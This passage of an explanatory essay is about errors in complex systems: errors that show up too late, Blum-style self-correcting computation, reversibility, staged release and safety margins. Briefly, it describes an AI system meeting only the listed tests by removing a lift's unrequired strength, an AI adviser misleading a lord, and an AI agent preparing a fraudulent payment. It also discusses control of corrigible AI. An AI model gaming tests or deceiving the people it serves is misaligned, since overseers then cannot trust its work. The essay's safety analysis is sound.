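The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and some of its data look wrong. One table lists a 100 per cent error rate for Llama 4 Maverick on a test with two options per question, where guessing would get about half right. Another lists the same model as answering only 7 per cent of high-school mathematics questions correctly, where guessing among four options would get about 25 per cent. The most likely explanation is a scoring fault. The experiments meant to confirm the paper's theorems depend on these figures, though the theorems themselves don't.

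### Errors that reveal themselves too late

An error that matters usually has effects, and the effects can reveal it. Facebook's engineers discovered their error because files went missing. Waiting for errors to cause trouble and then fixing them is reasonable when the first trouble is small or reversible, but it fails when the first visible effect cannot be undone.

One example in Wentworth's essay is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test could have revealed its main harm, because that took decades of large-scale use to appear. Countries eventually banned it, but the bans did not help people the lead had already harmed. In an imagined example, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The generator works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online. The design can easily be turned into a bomb, but the owner never thought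 to ask about that, and testing the generator would not have led them to ask.

Advice from an AI system might not help either. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI system warns the lord that the powder will explode, while another says the work is a magic ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, even after hearing them argue. He could test the powder, but only by following instructions he doesn't understand and risking an explosion.

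Wentworth acknowledges that organisations have long hidden their own problems without destroying humanity, but he replies that twentieth-century technology was rarely powerful enough for a hidden error to do that much harm. This is plausible, but the essay relies on stories and analogies, so it doesn't show how many of an advanced system's errors would first appear as a disaster. Some of the problems in the stories have fairly simple remedies. Before publishing each new design, a company could require someone to ask how it might be misused. That would have caught the generator's fault, but it wouldn't catch a danger nobody had thought of.

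People also disagree about how far careful trial and error could go with AI. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, starts from a fairly powerful system that is mostly under control and accepts correction in situations like those in its training. It examines whether developers could work step by step from there to a system that accepts correction in all situations. The essay presents this as a possibility worth taking seriously, but describes trying to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and likely to fail.

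### Correcting an error without finding it

The correction loop starts with noticing an error, but some calculations can be corrected without noticing one. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains a method for this that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised for programs that are usually right.

The simplest version applies to linear functions, for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Suppose a program P is meant to multiply numbers by 7 and keep the last two digits. Its inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and all additions and subtractions wrap round, so that 99 + 1 gives 0. The program is right on 99 of the 100 inputs, but for 12 it returns 48 instead of 84.

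Someone who wants the answer for *x* = 12 doesn't ask for it directly. Instead, they pick a random number *r* and calculate

P(x + r) − P(r)

If *r* is 35, the program correctly returns 29 for the input 47 and 45 for the input 35. Subtracting 45 from 29 gives −16, which wraps round to the right answer, 84. The user has avoided the faulty input without knowing that it was faulty.

The method fails only if one of the two calls uses a faulty input. That happens here when *r* is 0, which makes *x* + *r* equal 12, and when *r* is 12. So 2 of the 100 possible values of *r* give a wrong answer. More generally, as the lecture notes *SelfTestingCorrecting* explain, adding a random number to *x* gives another random number, so each call has the program's average chance of being wrong, whatever *x* is. If P is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, one try gives a wrong answer at most 2 per cent of the time.

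Repeating the calculation with fresh random numbers makes it far more reliable. The most common of five answers can be wrong only if at least three of the tries go wrong. The chance of that is at most

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or less than 1 in 10,000. Asking for P(12) directly five times would give 48 every time.

The method works only if the program is right on most inputs, and a second procedure tests this without a list of correct answers. It picks random pairs of numbers and checks whether P(a + b) equals P(a) + P(b). A program that always returned 0 would pass this test, so the procedure also checks that raising an input by 1 raises the answer by 7. For a related task, multiplying numbers and keeping the remainder, Warmbrand reports that about 6,900 random tests of the first kind and 190 of the second are enough to reject, with 99 per cent probability,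 any program that is wrong on at least 1 in 16 inputs.

The same approach works for multiplying whole numbers, polynomials and some matrices. In each of these tasks, you can work out the answer to any question from the answers to randomly chosen questions. Contract disputes and safety assessments don't have this property. Nobody knows how to combine answers about randomly chosen AI systems into an answer about the one a company wants to release. Asking a model the same question in different words is not a substitute, because every wording is about the same case and the model can make the same mistake each time.

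### Limiting the harm from errors nobody has found

For work without such mathematical structure, people can still limit the damage from errors they haven't found, for example by keeping actions reversible. A bank that holds payments overnight can cancel one that turns out to be wrong in the morning. But this only works if someone notices the error while the action can still be reversed. If a hospital keeps backups of its records for 30 days and a fault damages a record 60 days before anyone notices, every backup contains the damaged version. Google's faulty cores once caused a storage system to delete data that was still in use. Other actions, such as publishing a dangerous design, can't be reversed at all.

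Developers can also release a system in stages. Suppose a new product would seriously harm one user in 10,000. Releasing it to a million people at once would harm about 100 of them. If the company starts with 10,000 people, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is harmed. If people recognise only 30 per cent of cases as the product's fault, the chance of a warning falls to 26 per cent. Even if people would recognise every case, seeing none would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The company could wait longer before expanding the release, but a harm like leaded petrol's might take decades to appear. A small trial would also miss harm that occurs only when use is widespread, such as a market crash after thousands of traders follow the same faulty advice.

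Engineers add a safety margin when they can't rule out mistakes in their calculations. If a lift cable can hold ten times the expected load, an engineer who underestimates the load by half does no harm, even if nobody finds the mistake. This works when errors are likely to be smaller than the margin, but software errors are often larger, as when core 59 returned 0 instead of 156. Optimisation can also remove the margin. If a company asks an AI system to make the lift as cheap as possible while still passing a list of tests, the system can cut the cost by removing any spare strength that the tests don't require.

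The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to give it less access than its safety assessment would justify. If an agent had been cleared to manage a company's payments, the company might at first let it only prepare them for a person to send. This would limit the damage if the assessment were wrong, but the company would save much less time than it had hoped. The agent could also still do harm with the access it had, for example by preparing a fraudulent payment that an employee who trusts it then sends.
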